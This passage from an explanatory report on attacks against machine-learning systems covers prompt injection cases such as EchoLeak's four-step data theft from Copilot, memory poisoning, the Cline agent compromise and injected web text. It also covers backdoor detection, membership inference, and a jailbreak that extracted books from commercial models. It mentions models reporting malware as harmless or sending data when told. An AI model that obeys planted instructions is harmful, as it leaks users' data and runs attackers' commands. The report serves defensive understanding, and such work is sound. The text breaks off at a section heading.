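Practical detectors get around this by assuming something about the attack. Trigger reconstruction assumes that the trigger is small, and Microsoft's scanner assumes that the model has memorized it. Khaddaj and colleagues built a detector on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, for example with a weaker trigger or one spread through the input.

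Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent does as well as what its model contains. If a system asks a person to approve risky commands, or runs them in an isolated environment, it can stop a malicious download even when nobody has found the trigger.

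## Prompt injection and planted content in language model systems

Prompt injection can make an agent run an attacker's command even if nobody has tampered with its model. The attacker may only need to send an email or edit a web page, whereas a backdoor attack requires corrupting the model's training.

Vassilev and colleagues call a prompt injection direct when the attacker is the system's user, who might type instructions that conflict with the developer's system prompt. In an indirect injection, a third party places instructions in material the model reads, and the victim is often the user.

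### Instructions and data in one stream

When someone asks a chatbot to summarize a document, the model receives the developer's instructions S, the user's request U and the document D as one sequence of tokens, and repeatedly computes

P(next token | S, U, D and the answer so far)

A token in D can affect this probability just as a token in S or U can. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give S priority, which makes a sentence in D less likely to control the answer. But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that the software doesn't enforce.

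Conventional software can avoid this problem, for example by sending a database a command and a customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that plain language has no fixed format that a developer could check it against. A model also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users ask assistants to follow recipes and deal with requests in their email.

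Prompt injection differs from evasion because it can succeed without a classification error. A model may interpret a malicious email correctly and still follow the instructions in it. The two can overlap, as in the malware described earlier that contained an instruction for AI analyzers to report nothing harmful. Unlike poisoning, prompt injection leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so its direct influence ends when the text is no longer in the input. The term "knowledge base poisoning" can confuse this distinction because it refers to planting documents in a collection that an application searches, which changes the model's input but not its parameters.

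### A mail assistant and a stranger's message

Suppose Maya asks an assistant that can read and send her email to summarize the morning's messages. In one, a colleague moves a meeting to 3 p.m. In another, a stranger asks any AI system reading the message to end its summary with the word "pineapple". The application adds both messages to Maya's request and passes everything to the model. If the model treats the stranger's sentence as part of its task, Maya gets a correct summary followed by "pineapple".

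To send an email, the model writes a short structured request, which the application carries out. The application can't determine whether Maya's words or the stranger's led the model to write the request, so the stranger could ask for something more harmful than a stray word.

| Violation | What the stranger's text asks for | Result if the model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | A long, pointless task before the summary | Maya waits and may get no summary |
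| Integrity | A summary that puts the meeting at 5 p.m. | Maya misses the meeting |
| Privacy | A copy of the colleague's message | The stranger reads Maya's mail |

Vassilev and colleagues describe research demonstrations of all three violations. They also warn that a message could contain instructions for the assistant to send copies of it to everyone in the user's address book, which would make it a worm. If each compromised assistant writes to 50 new people and 4 percent of the recipients' assistants comply, it compromises two more on average and the worm spreads. At 1 percent, the average is 0.5 and the worm dies out.

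### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security reported a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organization's emails and files. An outsider could steal confidential data by sending an employee one email. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack worked:

1. The email's instructions read like an ordinary request to a person, which got them past Microsoft's prompt injection detector.
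2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal information.
3. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter that removed outside links missed the form in which Copilot wrote this one.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. It blocked unfamiliar websites, but the attackers routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passed the data on to them.

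The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on June 11, saying it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak therefore counts as demonstrated but not realized, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their paper's title. The last step of the attack relied on how software loads images, not on the language model. Blocking that step would have kept the data inside the organization even after Copilot had followed the attacker's instructions.

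Similar attacks continued after EchoLeak was fixed. In August 2026, researchers got Copilot to leak a password and got xAI's assistant Grok to leak users' chats, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). Grok was still leaking data about two months after xAI learned of the flaw.

### Planted memories

Some assistants save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. An attacker who gets a sentence into this memory needs to succeed only once, because the application then adds the sentence to future inputs. The effect can last as long as that of poisoning, but the model's parameters do not change, and deleting the saved sentence ends the effect.

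In a 2024 demonstration, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page or document could plant a memory in ChatGPT that made it send later conversations to him. OpenAI then closed the route used to send the data. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that poisoned memory was also one of four ways in which research teams broke AI agents in demonstrations within ten days in July 2026.

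Companies have tried a milder version on real users. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that it had found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Many of the prompts were behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI", which opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. A third party wrote the text, but it arrived as if the user had typed it, so it doesn't fit neatly into either the direct or the indirect category. The technique counts as realized, but Microsoft recorded attempts and didn't measure how many assistants changed their recommendations.

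### Instructions on public web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387 injections. The search would have missed injections with unusual wording, so the true number is probably higher.

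Few of these injections came from outsiders tampering with someone else's site. Site operators wrote 80.6 percent of the injections in the crawl, and only 1.8 percent came from comments and other user posts. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was a request for random numbers.

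The researchers also tested whether such text works, in 5,200 trials with 13 models summarizing web pages. Smaller models complied up to 8 percent of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent, presumably because the format showed where a sentence came from, such as a hidden comment. Even a rate of 0.2 percent would mean two successes if 1,000 assistants read the same page. These rates are for the mostly crude injections already on the web, so they don't show what a skilled attacker could achieve.

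Google ran a similar search and also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but they rarely used the more advanced methods researchers had published. Malicious injections increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could represent a small number of pages.

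Some of the people planting these instructions are criminals. In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The company calls this a bypass in a heading, but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two more campaigns, a payment scam posing as software documentation and an imitation of a cryptocurrency service. Their operators first raised the pages in search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. None of these reports identifies a victim.

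### The Cline release

An attack on the coding tool Cline reached users. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports filed on GitHub. The agent could run commands, and its prompt included the title of each report. Anyone with a GitHub account could file one. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes how he found the flaw and tested it on his own copy of the project, where Claude ran his code in every attempt. He told Cline about the flaw on January 1, 2026, got no substantive response, and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent that day.

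By then, someone else had exploited it. Bargury, in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), recovered a deleted report from late January whose title contained a prompt injection, copied from Khan's public test project, to make the agent install the attacker's code. According to Bargury's reconstruction, that code tampered with files that Cline's nightly release process reused, which let the attacker steal the credentials for publishing new versions. The recovered report is important evidence because Khan had considered the agent the most likely way in but could not confirm it. The later steps are less certain because the attacker had deleted the scripts that carried them out.

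Cline tried to cancel the stolen credentials but deleted the wrong one. On February 17, the attacker used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* states that this was the only change and that the version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines compromised could be lower than the headline's figure, because one computer can download a package several times and automated systems also download packages.

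OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the same account had also tested a project that another company set up for bug hunters. Bargury concludes that the evidence fits a research demonstration better than a malicious campaign. The attack still counts as realized, because an outsider used stolen credentials to put software on people's computers without permission. Only the first step used prompt injection, and the rest was conventional hacking.

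### Printed instructions

Attackers can also print instructions on physical signs, which a model reads through a camera. Unlike the stickers described earlier, which made a classifier misidentify a stop sign, these signs work when the model reads them correctly. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used a computer search to find effective wording and designs for signs, and tested them on drones and vehicles controlled by models that process both images and language. The signs succeeded in up to 95.5 percent of trials with a drone system that tracks objects and 81.8 percent with a driving system.

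The researchers also fooled a small robotic car with real printed signs. This is good evidence that the attack can work outside a simulation, but it doesn't show that a production car would follow such signs. A car with a separate sign detector and fixed driving rules may never treat the words on a poster as an instruction. If a car does use a language model, it can't ignore all written text, because it has to follow temporary detour signs, so it needs some way to tell whether a sign is official.

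### Donald Trump and the rabies posts

Planted content can mislead a model without containing instructions. In June 2026, the Reddit posts mentioned earlier led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The post quoted by AdNews was an obvious joke, claiming that Vice President JD Vance had died aged 205 after infecting Trump with a bite. It contained false statements but no instructions to the model, so it was not prompt injection in the strict sense.

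Search explains DuckDuckGo's false summary much better than training does, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" the information. The post gave June 7 as the date of Trump's death, and Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, described the summary on June 25. Dellinger lists five models that DuckDuckGo was using, and at least three of them, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, before anyone could have trained them on a post about June 2026.

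Someone with access to the system could settle such questions with a few tests.

| Test | Result if search carried the falsehood | Result if training carried it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with search turned off | The falsehood disappears | The falsehood remains |
| Read the pages the system retrieved | At least one contains it | None needs to contain it |
| Remove those pages and ask again | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
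| Compare its first appearance with the end of the model's training data | It may be newer | It must be older |

Both routes can operate at once, and a leading question can produce a false answer without either. For example, a model asked how Trump died may accept the premise and invent a cause. The tester should therefore word questions neutrally and include some false stories that nobody has published. If the model affirms those as often as the planted stories, planted text doesn't explain its false answers.

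### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. It publishes huge numbers of articles but attracts few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that it is aimed at AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. Some answers linked to the network's articles.

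*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and reached a different conclusion. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites. The researchers attributed these references mainly to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. If nobody else has written about an obscure false claim, a search for it will mostly find the sites where it originated.

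The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard built its questions around falsehoods that the network was known to spread, and some were leading or imitated a user who wanted disinformation. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary user would see the false claims. The study by Alyukov and colleagues was small and covered fewer chatbots, so it can't rule out a larger effect elsewhere.

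Neither study examined the chatbots' training data. A link to one of the network's articles is evidence that the claim came through search, but an answer without a link could draw on either search or training data. Some of the network's articles may well be in training datasets, since its sites are public and numerous. To show that these articles changed a model, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without them, or at least find that a model repeats the network's distinctive claims with search turned off. The evidence so far supports the view that the network can influence answers through search, but its influence through training is unproven.

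### Defenses

Developers mark outside documents as untrusted, run detectors that look for injected instructions, and train models to give the system prompt priority over other text. These measures stop many crude attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the papers introducing them had reported attack success rates near zero. Many defenses for image classifiers had also failed against adapted attacks years earlier.

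Even a good detector can fail against repeated attempts. If it misses 1 percent of attacks and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different messages has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that developers "solve" before moving on.

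Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest designing applications on the assumption that some injections will succeed. Maya's assistant could use two models with different permissions. The first reads the stranger's email but has no tools, and can return only a date and a time. The second can send mail but never receives the email's text. The stranger could still make the first model return the wrong time, but could not use either model to forward the colleague's message.

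Such restrictions make an assistant less useful. One that never reads outside email can't be manipulated by a stranger's message, but it also can't summarize a customer's complaint. In Cline's case, restricting the agent would have made it only slightly less useful. Khan recommended letting it read files and handle reports without general permission to run commands, which it did not need to sort the reports.

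## Privacy attacks on training data

EchoLeak could have exposed documents that Copilot had just retrieved. A model can also leak information about the records it was trained on, even after its owner has deleted those records. The attacker doesn't need to plant anything and may only have to send ordinary queries and study the answers.

### What an attacker could learn about one hospital's patients

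Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients at its HIV clinic will miss an appointment. The training data is the records of 1,000 of the clinic's patients, including a man named Daniel. Each record contains the patient's age, postcode, smoking habits and test results. The hospital also trains a language model on the doctors' notes.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What it could reveal |
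|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Daniel's record, or most of it | Daniel was a patient at the clinic, so he has HIV |
| Attribute inference | Daniel's record with one field missing | The missing field, such as whether he also has hepatitis |
| Reconstruction | Statistics the hospital published, or the model | The records of individual patients |
| Property inference | The model | A fact about the whole group, such as that 30 percent have hepatitis |
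| Training data extraction | The language model | A passage from a doctor's note about Daniel |

Reconstruction can work on published statistics alone, without machine learning. If a hospital reports that the five patients on a ward have an average age of 50, and that the four non-smokers average 45, the smoker must be 5 × 50 − 4 × 45 = 70 years old. An attacker with thousands of overlapping statistics can write thousands of equations like this and have a computer solve them.

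Recovering records from a trained model is harder. Vassilev and colleagues note that one method, model inversion, produces something typical of a whole class rather than an actual training example. Another method recovers an actual example, but assumes the attacker already has all the other training examples.

Attribute inference exposes the training data only to the extent that including Daniel's record improved the attacker's guess about him. If most people of his age and habits have hepatitis, an attacker could guess that he has it even if the hospital had never held his record.

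### From a loss threshold to shadow models

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss suggests that the model has seen an example before. The simplest membership inference attack, by Yeom and colleagues, sets a threshold τ, such as the average loss on the training data:

guess "in the training data" if L(θ, x, y) < τ

A low loss doesn't prove that an example was in the training data, because some examples are easy to classify. A message that repeats "prize" twenty times will have a low loss whether or not the spam filter trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack that infers membership from loss, using a classifier trained on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack was right 60 percent of the time on an equal mix of members (images in the training data) and non-members. But only 48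 percent of the 1 percent of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rates most likely to be members, were members, and none of the 1 percent with the highest losses were. The attack was good at identifying non-members, but attackers usually want to identify members.

Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. Because the attacker knows what data went into each shadow model, they can see how such models respond to members (records in the training data) and non-members. They then train another model to recognize the difference. The attack can take thousands of shadow models, and it doesn't account for some records being easier to predict than others.

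The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, uses shadow models to find out what is normal for one particular record:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. They ask each one for the probability p of the record's correct label, and convert it to a score, s = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. They fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
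4. They get the real model's score for the record and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their tests. Each CIFAR-10 model took about six minutes to train, so training all 256 would take a little over a day on the same equipment. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the target record, which the attacker can train before choosing a target.

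### What a score of 4.5 proves

Suppose Daniel's record has scores that follow N(4, 1), a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1, when it was in the training data, and N(2, 1) when it was not. The hospital's model gives it a score of 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 98.9 percent for the correct label. The likelihood ratio is

e^(−(4.5 − 4)²/2) / e^(−(4.5 − 2)²/2) = e³ ≈ 20

This score is therefore about 20 times as likely if Daniel's record was in the training data. How confident the attacker should be also depends on the prior, the probability they gave to membership before the attack:

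odds after the attack = likelihood ratio × odds before the attack

From an even prior, the odds become 20 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. If the attacker had picked Daniel from a population in which 1 percent were patients, the odds would be 20 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.2, a probability of 17 percent. With that prior, the attacker would need a score of about 6.8 to reach 95 percent, and only about three members in 1,000 score that high.

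### Why false positives matter so much

The true positive rate is the share of members that an attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose the 1,000 patients live in a city of 100,000, and an attacker tests everyone. With a true positive rate of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, the attack flags 500 patients and 4,950 other people, so only about 9 percent of the people it flags are patients. With a true positive rate of 5 percent and a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, an attack flags 50 patients and about 10 other people. This attack misses far more patients, but the attacker can act on the result because about 83 percent of the people it flags are patients.

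Average accuracy hides this difference. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05 percent of the time about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is practically useless. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. The table uses a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs in 100 classes.

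| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models of Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

Better training can remove much of LiRA's advantage. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) used standard techniques to reduce overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples much more closely than new ones. On CIFAR-10, the share of members LiRA found at the same false positive rate fell from 10.3 to 2.7 percent, and to 0.5 percent when they also started from a model pretrained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6 to 94.1 percent with the first techniques alone, and to 97.0 percent with pretraining added.

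Jebreel and colleagues also made the attacker choose the cutoff score using shadow models, because a real attacker has no list of the target's members. When the target was trained with the techniques against overfitting but without pretraining, 91 percent of the records LiRA flagged were members if 10 percent of candidates were members, and 67 percent were if 1 percent of candidates were. Repeated runs also flagged quite different records. They accept that an attacker could still use such a result to decide whom to investigate further, but it would be weak evidence against any one person.

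### Language models and flawed tests

LiRA takes a lot of compute to use on a language model, because every shadow model must be pretrained. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 4,000 small models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, to run it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

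When the models were trained once on a standard amount of data, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeating the data made the attack easier. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Other researchers had reported an AUC of about 0.8 with attacks that needed much less computation, but many of their tests were flawed. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with a popular test, WikiMIA. Its members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and its non-members were articles from 2023 onward. A program can tell these apart by their wording, without using the language model. One that only counted words identified 94.7 percent of the members at a false positive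 rate of 5 percent, far more than the best attack published on that test.

Wang and colleagues built a fairer test using models whose developers had published the training data, its order and saved copies of the model from partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data, so the text used to train a saved copy should be of the same kind as the text used later in training. The researchers tried six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly better than guessing. They did not include LiRA because it would have required too much computation.

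Shi, Xiang and colleagues got somewhat better results in *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026). They matched members and non-members by vocabulary, and by date and quality where they could, then ran 18 attacks on models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Two attacks tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them just compares the model's loss on a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. That attack scored 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on data from a middle stage of training, largely because curated math problems were easy to detect. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

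Even the 0.59 could be a little too high. Shi and colleagues discarded non-members that shared much wording with the training data, and Wang and colleagues warn that filtering only one group can make the two groups differ. A word-counting program could not tell the members from the non-members, but it might miss subtler differences. This kind of bias makes models appear to memorize more than they do. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for it.

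These results concern pretraining data, which is used to train a model from scratch. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that the attacks work much better on fine-tuning data and on private examples a developer puts in the prompt. The hospital would probably fine-tune an existing model on its notes, so the attacks' weak results on pretraining data should not reassure Daniel.

### Memorization and extraction

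Extraction depends on memorization, where a model's parameters hold enough information to reproduce a particular training example. Some memorization may be unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, on some tasks, a model has to memorize training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data. Earlier research also found that larger language models memorize more, and that language models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in the training data.

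Researchers usually test for memorization by giving a language model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The probability of an exact match is the product of the probabilities the model gives each correct token. If each probability is 0.99, the model reproduces all 50 tokens about 60 percent of the time, but at 0.9 this falls to about 0.5 percent.

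An attacker may be able to detect that a record was in the training data without being able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA had marked most confidently as members of one model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, but even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data, in the best-known extraction from a commercial product. The prompts were simple and unrelated to the passages it output, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Nasr and colleagues could not see OpenAI's training data, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

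### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues recovered far longer texts from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They chose books because courts are considering whether models contain illegal copies of copyrighted works. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around refusals. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order.

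| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak used | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

Each figure comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. Most attempts on other books recovered 10 percent or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter and may have memorized more than it produced. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and the attack failed on every model. They told the companies in September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the systems three months later.

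Training a model to refuse such requests seems to hide memorized text without removing it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. In one experiment, they trained the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and then asked for passages from books by other authors. The prompts described the plot without quoting the book. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 consecutive words of a book. Afterwards, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books, with unbroken runs of more than 460 words.

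Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, but fine-tuning on computer-generated stories had little effect. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data and the generated stories were not, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning reactivates text the models had already stored.

The 85 to 90 percent figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it counts matches as short as five words and combines 100 attempts at each passage. In the tests on other authors' books, 76.6 percent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. Long runs were more common for some books, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 percent of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

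Famous novels are easy to extract from a model because copies and quotations are all over the web, and anyone can look up the opening lines to use as a prompt. A note about a private individual might appear in the training data only once, and an attacker might not know enough of it to write a useful prompt. Success in extracting novels is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker could extract a private record.

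### The census attack on itself

The largest claimed reconstruction used published statistics rather than a machine learning model. Researchers at the US Census Bureau worked backward from the published 2010 census tables to individual records, much as in the hospital ward example, and then matched those records with a file that contained names. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) reports that the researchers claimed to have reidentified 179 million people, about 58 percent of the population. Vassilev and colleagues credit the Bureau's research with motivating its use of differential privacy for the 2020 census.

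Muralidhar rejects the claim, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables and that each one gives people different identities. If the hospital had published only the average age of 50, the five patients could all be 50, or 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Muralidhar wants proof that the reconstruction is unique, or at least that most reconstructions match the same person to the same record.

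It is reasonable to demand that of anyone who claims to have identified a particular person, but a reconstruction can do harm without being unique. If every possible solution contains the same record for the only 80-year-old on a street, that record is revealed even if the solutions disagree about the neighbors. It is harder to say how an outsider would know which matches to trust, since only the Bureau can compare them with the confidential originals. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, point to a public archive for repeating the work and note that journal referees could check the calculations on confidential data. Those checks can establish that the matches are correct, but not that an outsider could have recognized them as correct.

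### No documented criminal use

There appears to be no public case of a criminal using any of these attacks. Researchers carried out every attack above. Vassilev and colleagues describe real-world cases of evasion and poisoning, but none of privacy attacks on training data. By MITRE's definitions, extraction counts as demonstrated because it worked on commercial models. The membership inference results above come from research models, so they show only that the attack is feasible.

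Some cases may have gone unnoticed, because these attacks leave little trace except queries, which can look like any other user's. But criminals have little reason to use them. An attacker who wants to know whether Daniel was in the clinic's data must already have most of his record, while someone who breaks into the hospital's database gets all 1,000 records directly.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one record, whatever method they use. It requires an algorithm M to include some randomness. The algorithm satisfies differential privacy with a budget of ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs S,

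P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

When ε is small, the algorithm behaves almost the same with or without Daniel's record. A common looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for a rare failure.

Suppose 300 of the clinic's patients have hepatitis, including Daniel. Before publishing the total, the hospital adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The noise has an average size of 1/ε, so the published figure is off by an average of 1 when ε is 1 and 10 when ε is 0.1. A reader who sees 300.6 can't tell whether the true total is 300 or 299.

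To train a model this way, the developer computes a separate gradient for each example and shrinks any that are too large. They then add random noise to the total before updating the parameters, so that no single record can influence the model much. This takes more computation and usually makes the model less accurate.

### An epsilon of 1 and an epsilon of 19.61

The definition limits membership inference. The likelihood ratio for any output can be at most e^ε, and the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate. In Daniel's example, the likelihood ratio was e³, so the hospital's training method can't have satisfied the strict definition with an ε below 3.

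| ε | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest certainty from an even prior | Highest certainty from a 1% prior | Most members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 19.61 | 328 million | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% | 100% |

Jebreel and colleagues regard a privacy budget of 1 or less as meaningful. The 2020 census used 19.61, according to Vassilev and colleagues. With a budget that large, the mathematical guarantee alone would not prevent an attacker from going from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

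The formula describes the worst case, and the calculation behind ε often overstates the actual leakage, so an attacker couldn't necessarily do this with the 2020 census. Budgets also add up when an organization publishes several statistics about the same people, so a release with many tables can have a large total even if each table is noisy. But at an ε of 19.61, the guarantee itself rules out almost nothing, so evidence that people's answers are safe has to come from tests of the published data.

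In differential privacy, even a small ε protects only one record at a time. If one person has ten records, the limit for all ten is 10ε, so an ε of 1 allows a likelihood ratio of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The same is true of a passage that appears ten times in a language model's training data. Differential privacy also does not guarantee protection against copying the model itself, and researchers who used it against property inference have reported negative results.

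If Daniel later asks the hospital to delete his record, deleting it from the dataset does not remove its influence on the model. The hospital can retrain the model without the record, either from the beginning or from a copy saved before it was trained on the record. It can also try to remove the record's influence by adjusting the model's parameters, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

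### Privacy auditing

An auditor can measure leakage by attacking the model. One method is to add canaries to the training data, which are artificial records designed to be easy to recognize, and then test how well an attack detects them. For the strict definition, the limit on membership inference then gives a minimum value for ε:

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 8.4 percent of the training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The true positive rate was 84 times the false positive rate, so apart from sampling error, the training method can't have satisfied ε-differential privacy for any ε below ln 84 ≈ 4.4. An audit with this result would disprove a developer's claim of ε = 1.

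An audit can't prove that a privacy guarantee holds, because a stronger attack might find more leakage, especially if the attacker can also tamper with the training data. It gives only a lower limit on leakage, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend using audits alongside theoretical analysis, which gives an upper limit.

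## Model extraction: copying a model through its outputs

An outsider could copy the hospital's model as well as violate the privacy of the HIV patients whose records it was trained on. In model extraction, the outsider sends queries to the model and uses the answers to work out its parameters or copy its behavior.

Some attackers want the model's exact parameters. Others want a functional equivalent, which gives the same answers but may have different parameters. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model on the original's answers and only needs it to perform well, even if its answers sometimes differ from the original's.

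*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a copy's accuracy (how often it is right) from its fidelity (how often it agrees with the original). Suppose the hospital's model is right about 90 percent of patients. A copy could also be right about 90 percent but make all its mistakes on other patients, in which case the two would agree on only 80 percent. The researchers found 97 papers on copying a model's behavior, 47 of them about image classifiers. Few of those 47 used comparable setups, so it is hard to say which attack works best.

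Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy attack because researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where cybersecurity would say "confidentiality". Copying a model can also make it easier to recover private data about the people it was trained on. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues considered a face recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces directly from the model would have taken about 800,000 queries. The researchers instead copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed the faces from the copy on their own computer.

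### Recovering a model with three queries

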